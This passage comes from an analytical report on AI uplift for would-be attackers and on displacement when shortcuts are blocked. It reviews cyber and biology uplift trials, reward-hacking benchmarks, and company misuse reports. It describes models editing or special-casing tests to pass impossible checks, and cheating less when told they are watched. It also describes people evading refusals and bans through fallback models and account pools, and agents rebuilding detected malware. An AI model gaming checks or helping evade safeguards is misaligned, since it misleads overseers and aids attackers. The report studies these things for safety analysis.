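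*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found clearer signs that AI helps. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight cyber tasks. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% range 0.16 to 1.71), but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers pooled the effects from the eight tasks. Among participants who worked both with and without the AI-written code, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

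Results from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. Mitchell's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams. Among elite teams the ratio reached 4.1, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. One plausible reason is that experts can tell when the software is going wrong. If so, AI would mainly increase the harm done by people who could already switch.

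Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a competition, not a randomised trial, though it calls the results a controlled dataset. The 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams had registered as one or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures also come from Hack The Box, which hosted the competition.

### Handing the attack to an agent

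A chatbot tells a person what to do, whereas an AI agent can run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested Claude Code, a commercially available agent, on the same RAND challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. Earlier, people with technical backgrounds had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours to work.

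Advice leaves a person with a lot to do. They have to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer, carry out the instructions and explain what went wrong. Small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the advice is right 95% of the time at each step, and a novice applies right advice correctly 80% of the time. Without second attempts, the chance of finishing is

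(0.95 × 0.80)¹⁰ ≈ 6%

Perfect advice would raise this chance only to 11%. If software carried out each step itself with 95% reliability, the chance would be 60%. A capability gap can therefore remain after advice improves greatly, then mostly disappear when people can delegate the work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when novices used AI to answer questions. On two sets of biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.25 and 0.42, while the best models alone scored 0.49 and 0.61. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model scored 0.21.

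RAND's retest shows what an agent can do but not how many novices could use one, because Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves and report no new participants or control group. A novice would first have to install the software, which the researchers accept some would find daunting, and then notice when the agent was stuck. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on a target, so a fresh target might take longer and cost more. Even so, the supervision the researchers describe seems to require far less skill than the challenges did, so q for these challenges has probably risen a great deal.

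It is less clear how much q has risen for real attacks, because nobody was defending the test systems. An agent could make any number of conspicuous mistakes without anyone locking it out. In the ten-step example, a 10% chance of being locked out at each step would reduce the agent's chance of success from 60% to 21%. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and note that AI may be strengthening defence as well.

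UK AISI's tests have the same limitation. In its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 across models released over 18 months, and giving the agents more computing power improved the results without requiring skill from the operator. A more recent model finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which also quotes AISI's warning that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

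Tests on passive systems probably overstate the danger to a company with a competent security team. They better reflect the danger to an unpatched computer that nobody is watching, and an attacker who loses a well-defended target may well look for such a computer.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on biology produced much less evidence of uplift. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but no instruction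 in the techniques or equipment.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large reduction or more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is much better evidence that q was low than that AI left it unchanged. Even at the upper end of the range, only about 17% of novices with AI would have finished.

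Other outcomes suggest modest help. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). As in RAND's trial, AI seems to have helped people more with starting than with finishing.

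Earlier hands-on studies were short, or were pilots with at most ten participants, or both. One from December 2025 gave a basic genetic-engineering task to employees of an American national laboratory who had no bench experience. A group that small can suggest problems for a larger trial to examine, but cannot give a useful estimate of uplift.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The usual explanation for the weak laboratory results is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by sight whether they are healthy. Written advice conveys such skill badly. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users lost confidence in the models' usefulness, while people without AI became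 more convinced that it would have helped them.

The cell culture results fit this explanation poorly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. AI's benefit was also clearest on this task. Hands-on skill may be easier to pick up from videos and practice than the experts assumed, at least for some techniques.

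Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at another task, assembling pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 combined the right materials with a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task.

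The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of the 29 people with a workable plan, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. In the conversation logs, the models often gave wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose well may also have been better at the bench. Hands-on skill was a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. But bad advice also contributed to the failures, and better models can reduce that part even if users' hands-on skill doesn't improve.

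Computer-only tasks remove the hands-on obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold. (Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.) Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 attempting the programming tasks.

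AI made no significant difference on one virology task for which every participant received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it, which implies that much of AI's help elsewhere may have been in finding information. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards caused them difficulty. This is more worrying than RAND's result, in which half met refusals.

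If every AI model became unavailable and these novices fell back on internet searches, they would give about 30% as many correct answers. This figure is probably the closest any of these trials comes to a displacement share, but it measures correct answers rather than harm and holds only if everyone keeps trying.

AI's advantage over the internet is less consistent when people have to write a full plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological plans.

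Some participants wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day, but no group revised its plans without AI. This part of the study therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second day's work. A good plan also does not show that the person who wrote it could carry it out.

### Delegating work at the bench

Laboratory work is harder to delegate than hacking because a person or machine has to handle the materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, which a robotic laboratory made and measured. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. The system reduced the cost of producing a test protein by 40%.

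Two companies had built that system to improve one well-defined process, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could achieve alone. Someone who wanted to cause harm would have to pay for access to a similar laboratory, and its operator could notice what they were making. Delegating the lab work could therefore make up for a lack of hands-on skill while increasing the risk of detection.

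Agents also seem weak at deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that scientists had at 20 real decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the relevant knowledge.

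This score may understate the agents' ability. Reilly and colleagues, who work for a start-up, reworked tasks that an AI had solved too easily. They also graded the agents against the laboratory's own decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. But there are signs of the same weakness outside benchmarks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

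### Which costs fell, and how quickly the results date

AI agents appear to have sharply reduced the skill and time needed to switch to attacks on undefended computers, for very little money. In biology, AI has most clearly reduced the knowledge needed to answer questions at a computer and the time needed to learn one laboratory technique. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so its trial could not show whether AI makes them cheaper or easier to obtain.

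Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two fields. A hacking agent can run a command, see it fail and try another within seconds. A novice growing cells may wait days for a result and still not know which step went wrong, which leaves fewer chances to correct bad advice. The novice also still has to do the lab work.

None of these experiments measured the risk of being caught, which was by far the most common reason for stopping among the repeat offenders interviewed in Texas. Gains in skill may therefore increase displacement mainly among beginners.

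Harm also need not rise as much as ability does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These judgements concern a hypothetical result, but they suggest the forecasters expected other obstacles to remain.

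The findings also go out of date quickly. When RAND published its trial of 2025 chatbots in May 2026, a publicly available agent could solve the challenges that had defeated most participants. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's study, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose staff helped run the study. That study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the main evidence on hands-on uplift comes from systems more than a year old.

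METR proposes running such trials about every six months. It argues that trained staff are scarcer than money, and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. A useful addition would be a group of novices with an agent, alongside one with a chatbot and one with only the internet. In cyber, this would test whether real novices can match the results of RAND's researchers. In biology, it would show how much an agent helps when a novice still has to perform the experiment.

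## Experiments that close one shortcut to an AI model

When the actor is an AI model, researchers can measure displacement directly, which the uplift trials did not do. They can give the same model the same task once with a shortcut open and once with it closed. Ekblom could never observe how the London robbers would have behaved without the new screens. A single pair of runs proves little because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, but researchers can repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

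The shortcuts in these experiments are forms of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding model might change a failing test instead of fixing the program.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Programmers check software with tests that compare its output with the expected output. A pass usually doesn't show whether a model solved the problem or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the task description. Its "one-off" tasks change one expected output, and its "conflicting" tasks add a check that contradicts an existing one. No correct program can pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

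The experiments used two versions each of 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects, and 103 shorter puzzles adapted from LiveCodeBench. In the main SWE-bench experiments, models could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and report any that were flawed.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Cheating was much rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

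A language model wrote the contradictions, and some of the resulting tasks are defective. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the benchmark's changes had broken the test file. Repairing a file that won't run is not obviously cheating, so the published rates are a less reliable measure of cheating than the design suggests.

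### How much cheating survives when the tests are locked

Zhong and colleagues compared giving a model full, read-only and no access to the tests. Read-only access closes one shortcut, editing the tests, but leaves the others open. The most familiar is special-casing, in which the model writes an exception into the program for the case being tested.

How much cheating should remain after one shortcut is closed depends on how the model cheated before. Zhong and colleagues had a language model sort the successful cheats on conflicting tasks into four methods. The Claude models had edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 had used each method in more than 14% of cases, so editing the tests made up less than 58% of their cheating.

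*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) ran five newer Claude models on the conflicting tasks. Across the five models, 18% of all runs involved editing tests. These were 67% of the runs in which the models cheated, which implies that they cheated in about 27% of all runs.

| Model | Cheating with full access | Proportion done by editing tests | Cheating left if no run switches |
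|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Over 79% | Under 11% |
| o3 | 49% | 14–58% | 21–42% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 14–58% | 23–46% |
| Five newer Claude models | 27% | 67% | 9% |

The last column is a rough calculation, partly because the 2025 method shares combine two experimental set-ups while the cheating rates come from one. It shows that locking the tests could leave GPT-5 with nearly half or more of its cheating even if no run switched methods. That remainder is not displacement, because the model would have used those other shortcuts anyway. The displacement share is

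1 − (fall in total cheating) / (cheating previously done by editing tests)

Suppose a model cheats on 50% of tasks: on 40% by editing tests and on 10% in other ways. After researchers lock the tests, it cheats on 18%, a drop of 32 percentage points. More than a third of the cheating remains, but the displacement share is only 1 − 32/40, or 0.2.

Zhong and colleagues report that read-only access worked particularly well against models like Opus 4.1, and that other kinds of cheating continued. If all the blocked cheating had been displaced, Opus 4.1 would still have cheated on about half the tasks, so its displacement share must have been below 1. GPT-5's continued cheating is weak evidence of switching, because at least 23 percentage points of its cheating should have remained even without switching.

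Two features of the experiment may have made switching look rarer. The researchers enforced the lock by undoing any edits to the test files before scoring, so a model may have wasted submissions on edits that no longer counted. Some tasks also had broken test files, which a model can hardly pass without editing them, so the lock would stop cheating on those tasks even if the model was willing to switch.

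Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. The other shortcuts also depend on knowing what the tests check, so hiding the tests closes nearly all of them at once, much as the British courts did when they blocked 53 piracy sites. But models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating, when they couldn't see the tests. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss.

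*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild programs from scratch. With internet access, cheating rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5 mini to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations in the three models that cheated appreciably, and the researchers eventually cut off the internet. If that stopped the lookups and changed nothing else, 5–21% of the violations would remain. But Sonnet 4.6 had also read the source code of related software already stored on the machine, which an internet block would not prevent. The judges disagreed about whether this was cheating, so a count of displaced cheating would depend on how it was classified.

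### Giving the model a way to stop

In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, a model could not end a task by reporting that a test was flawed. It kept receiving feedback on its failed submissions and could try again, up to ten times. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

Some transcripts in *ImpossibleBench* look like displacement within a single run. GPT-5 at first refused to change a flawed test and submitted an honest solution, which scored zero. After five failed attempts, it altered the program to satisfy the contradictory checks. In another task, o3 reasoned that it could neither stop nor modify the test, and concluded that "My only option is to make the code pass this contradictory test." A model's stated reasoning may not be what determined its behaviour, but both models obeyed the ban on editing tests and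 still cheated.

Zhong and colleagues then let models flag a flawed task for a human and end the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller. For GPT-5, about five-sixths of the cheating disappeared even though the researchers closed no shortcuts. Making it easier to quit removed most of the reason to cheat, whereas many people in the OxyContin case may have switched because quitting was so hard. A displacement share measured without a way to stop may therefore be too high for a setting that has one.

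### Forbidding a shortcut

An instruction can also close a shortcut, if the model obeys it. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles, all of which told the models not to modify the tests. The models had no tools and could not edit the test file, but they could still cheat in other ways. How often they did so depended almost entirely on the prompt's wording. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. Under the strictest, which also told them to stop if they found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%.

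*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a single-author preprint, found much less switching in a newer model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off puzzles, always by special-casing. It never cheated on the conflicting versions of the same puzzles, where a single special case cannot satisfy both checks, even though it could have edited the test file. If the conflicting version counts as a block on special-casing, the displacement share is zero. The comparison is imperfect because an open contradiction may also make it more obvious that the test is wrong.

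Ghosh then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to special-case tests. On the 60 one-off puzzles used for this comparison, cheating fell from 22 cases to 1. Even if the remaining case used a different method, the displacement share would be only about 0.05.

*hacktrace* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found no cheating in 160 runs when the prompt said only that the tests were read-only. In a larger set of 4,000 runs with a similarly neutral prompt, it found 37 cheats, all on 10 of the 125 problems. These problems had honest solutions, so the model had less reason to cheat than in ImpossibleBench. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that strict prompts cut cheating on hacking challenges from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, though some models took up a kind of cheating they had not used before. Even if all the remaining cheating was new, it would amount to only about a quarter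 of what the prompts removed.

None of these models faced a penalty for being caught, so the experiments provide little evidence about the detection risk that stopped so many of the Texas offenders. Ghosh comes closest to testing it. Telling Sonnet 5.5 that an AI reviewer would read its work reduced cheating on the same 60 puzzles from 22 to 8, and telling it "This session is recorded" reduced cheating to 6. The model may have treated these sentences as a threat or as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The plain instruction reduced cheating more than either sentence, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

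### Whether stronger models switch more

A model that switches to another shortcut spends no money and faces no risk of arrest. The main obstacles are skill and the extra steps needed to find another method. A stronger model should therefore show more displacement, because the remaining shortcuts are easier for it.

There is some evidence that cheating takes skill. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, and suggested that a model may need time to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the opposite in puzzle games, where models generally cheated more as the games got harder. The two results are compatible because difficulty had different effects. Harder games made honest play less rewarding without necessarily making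 the planted shortcuts harder to use. In ImpossibleBench no honest solution could pass, so difficulty mainly made cheating harder.

But the model also has to be willing to cheat. Suppose a weaker model could use another shortcut on 30% of the tasks where it loses its first one, and would do so in half of those cases. Its displacement share is 0.15. A stronger model that could use another shortcut on 80% of such tasks, but would do so in only a tenth of those cases, has a share of 0.08.

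Stronger models do not seem to be steadily more willing to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the one-off puzzles, compared with 5.6% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for the smaller Haiku 5.5, though Opus 5.5 could presumably have written the same special cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) left several shortcuts open, including editing the tests, and found that cheating declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although part of that gap may reflect honest mistakes.

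Liang and colleagues ran a more direct experiment by making a shortcut more familiar. They first gave models ten jobs in which updating an outdated test was the right fix, and let them keep notes. With those notes, cheating on ImpossibleBench rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8, but by only 1 for Fable 5, the strongest of the five.

Across the five models, test editing rose from 18% to 36% of runs, while other cheating fell only from about 9% to 7% (inferred from the published proportions). The notes therefore mostly led models to cheat in runs where they would otherwise have been honest, and few runs switched from one kind of cheating to another. Editing a test is easy for any of these models, so the notes probably changed what they treated as acceptable more than what they could do.

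The range of methods a model uses also seems to depend on its developer. GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds of cheating, while Claude models with similar cheating rates relied on one. None of these studies calculates displacement shares for weaker and stronger models when the same shortcut is closed. Researchers could measure this by locking the tests for several models from one developer, keeping the prompt constant and recording the method used in every run. Stronger models are plausibly better able to switch methods, but there is little evidence that they switch more.

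### Models that are still learning

All these tests used already trained models on short, artificial tasks. In ImpossibleBench, a model had at most 50 turns to find another shortcut, and finding one had no lasting effect on the model. Training, by contrast, reinforces whatever earns a reward and may give a model thousands of attempts.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which models found leaked answers in one set of coding tasks. The models used these answers in 12% of all attempts, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward, so much of what training reinforced was cheating. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. Removing a leak does not undo what a model has already learned, and a model often rewarded for finding leaked answers may be more likely to look for the next leak.

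Outside coding, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) repeatedly patched the loopholes that models found in simulated rules. New loopholes kept accumulating through 100 rounds of training, often because a patch blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. Barnes's warning about a series of minor obstacles seems to apply here too. A low displacement share in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that the share would stay low in a model that trains against each new block.

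## Misuse reports from AI companies and public bodies

Unlike those experiments, misuse reports describe people who have real victims and police to avoid. AI companies write the reports after catching customers who used their models for crime, espionage or propaganda, and public bodies count victims' complaints.

A case in a misuse report may show that AI made a way of causing harm easier, or that someone moved to another channel after being blocked. Neither is enough to show that the displacement share rose, and none of the reports discussed below measures that share with and without AI.

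### Missing skills in the 2025 cases

Two early cases concern people who seem to have lacked the skills their crimes required. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a British seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller advertised on criminal forums and charged $400 to $1,200 per package. Anthropic's investigators thought the seller could not have written or repaired the difficult parts of the program without Claude, the company's AI model.

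If they were right, AI closed a capability gap for the seller, but it probably did less for the buyers. Criminals who couldn't write ransomware could already buy or rent it, so their obstacle was mostly money. Another seller helps them only by being cheaper or easier to find than the others. Anthropic did not report how many packages the seller sold or whether anyone used them.

The other case involves North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. The scheme is arguably itself a substitute channel, since it brings in money for a regime whose legal income is limited by sanctions. It used to rely on workers with years of specialised training, so the regime could send out only as many as it could train. Anthropic found workers who apparently could not write basic code or professional English unaided, yet passed interviews and kept their jobs.

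In the simple model, AI raised q, the fraction of people able to use the channel. The displacement share would have risen only if the regime also placed more workers or earned more from them. Anthropic thought each worker could now probably hold several jobs at once, but it had no count of jobs or wages before and after AI. The FBI assessments it cites put the scheme's earnings at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, without separating out what AI added.

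Both cases also rely on inferring people's abilities from what they asked a chatbot. Many competent programmers now ask a model to write code they could write themselves, so a long record of such requests may make them look more dependent than they are. Convenience is a less likely explanation for some of the North Korean questions. Anthropic's reconstructed examples include a request for help using Outlook, which a trained engineer doesn't normally need.

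### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
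|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, outside intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Claude graded technical sophistication from each person's prompts and tool use. Automated safety classifiers supplied part of the impact score, and human investigators assessed the consequences.

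Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact instead of multiplying them, because they wanted to notice dangerous activity before anyone was hurt. An account with 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 55, whereas multiplication would give zero. They accept that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores are a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but they do not measure harm. They also do not measure uplift, because nobody estimated what the same people could have done without AI.

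The rise from 33% to 56% could mean that banned users were doing more dangerous things, and their requests give some support for this. Requests to develop attack tools fell by 12% between the two halves of the year, while requests related to finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may also have contributed.

A change in which accounts entered the sample could produce the same rise. The 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail about their methods. Suppose the sample contained 100 accounts at medium risk or higher and 200 at low risk in the first half of the year, then 100 and 78 in the second half. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% with no increase in the number of dangerous users. Better models may also have raised the scores directly, because the vulnerability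 part of the score depends on what the model can do. The same person making the same request could score higher with a newer model.

The other finding relevant to switching costs is that skill predicted risk poorly. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the total score and found that it had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remainder. Differences in graded skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that skill is a weak indicator of how much an actor gains from AI.

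If AI were supplying the skill that people lacked, one would expect a weak correlation between skill and danger, but a weak correlation could have other causes. Errors in Claude's grades would weaken it. So would the selection of accounts, if investigators mainly noticed people who were either clearly skilled or clearly dangerous. The sample would then be missing unskilled people who did little harm, and including them would strengthen the correlation. Skilled users may also hide their intentions better, which would lower their threat scores.

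Most of the help also came early in an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The fraud discussions on Dread showed a similar pattern.

Each of the 832 bans was a block, so the banned accounts could have provided very good evidence on displacement. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the banned users came back, moved to another company's model or stopped.

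### Recovering from detection

Security companies block malicious software by learning to recognise it. Attackers then have to change the software before using it again, and detection is worthwhile partly because this takes time and labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently Russian, that had given this work to AI agents. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's tools, and rebuilt any detected tool until the products no longer recognised it. People intervened mainly to adjust the process. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

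This group already had its own tools and the skill to use them, so AI did not close a capability gap. It reduced the time and labour needed to recover from a block. How much that matters depends on how long a tool normally lasts. If a tool works for d days before defenders detect it, and the group then needs r days to rebuild it, the proportion of time during which it works is

d / (d + r)

Suppose a tool lasts 28 days and a team of programmers needs 14 days to rebuild it. It works 67% of the time. If agents can rebuild it in one day, it works 97% of the time, and detection has lost most of its value. To get back to 67%, defenders would have to detect each new version in 2 days instead of 28. (These numbers are invented, and a group with several tools would lose less from the detection of any one of them.)

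Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who could previously slow an attacker down with each new detection. It adds that capable attackers can get around detections faster than defenders produce them "at least in theory". That qualification is necessary because Anthropic published no rebuilding times, no figures for how long the rebuilt tools lasted, and no comparison with the group's earlier operations. Its argument also concerns detections that recognise known software. Systems that watch for suspicious behaviour may be harder to escape, and defenders can use AI to shorten d just as attackers use it to shorten r.

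Like Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic argues that cheaper attacks make marginal targets worthwhile. In one intrusion it describes, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic does not report how long these criminals took before they had AI, so the time AI saved them is unknown.

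### What blocked users did next

The September 2026 cases outside cyber operations are more useful for studying displacement because Anthropic blocked several users and saw at least some of what they did next. The table also includes the North Korean malware group from the 2025 report.

| Actor | Block | Response | Apparent cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virus researchers | Refusals, then account bans | Sent sensitive requests to other models and regained access to Claude | Some programming and a few days |
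| Another virus researcher | Filters on stronger models | Used weaker models | Less useful help |
| Alibaba | Ban on nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved to a second pool of accounts | Very little at the time |
| Zhipu | Cyber safeguards on Claude Fable | Moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model | Probably less capable help from the older model |
| North Korean malware group | Ban on two of four new accounts | Abandoned the other two | Unknown |

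The platform in the first row gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators found that the platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the developer regained access within days and then improved the fallback. Claude wrote much of the new code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

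This is a clear example of switching, and it shows how one person can do the set-up work for many others. Once the fallback existed, the scientists could switch models without extra effort, and perhaps without knowing it. A survey of individual scientists would have found almost no switching costs.

Whether any harm reappeared is much less clear. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and this kind of research can also contribute to vaccines and treatments. The displacement share could therefore be close to 1 when measured in blocked requests but zero when measured in harm.

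The researcher in the second row got help only from Anthropic's weakest models, over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic attributes this to the filters on its stronger models and judges that the help was mainly clerical. If Anthropic is right on both points, nearly all the blocked requests may have moved to the weaker models but lost much of their value. The London robbers similarly turned to gun threats, which mostly failed. However, Anthropic does not describe the researcher trying a stronger Claude model, and the researcher may have had another company's model open at the same time.

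Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI developers, Alibaba and Zhipu, of using fraudulent accounts for covert distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Switching cost Alibaba almost nothing at that point because it had already paid to set up the second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 but did not separate those before the ban from those after it, which would have allowed a rough estimate of the displacement share.

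Zhipu's behaviour is the closest match to the economic models. Its researchers first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, according to Anthropic because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The preferred channel, the block, the next-best channel and the reason for choosing it are on record, but there is no record of how much Zhipu obtained from the substitutes compared with what it would have obtained from Fable.

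Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account alone should be treated with caution. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. The agencies' statement supports Anthropic's general accusation, but not the details of who switched to what.

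The North Korean malware group created four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic banned two before the group could use them, and the group never returned to the others. Anthropic reports that the wider campaign continued, developed new malicious software and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims. Anyone looking only at activity on Claude would have concluded that the group had given up. The group may have moved to a different model, or it may have carried on without AI, in which case the ban prevented little harm.

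Another group, Russian-speaking criminals who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, tried more than a dozen ways to get the substitute they wanted, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. This looks like a capability gap, but it hardly stopped them, because they had stolen access to models already on sale.

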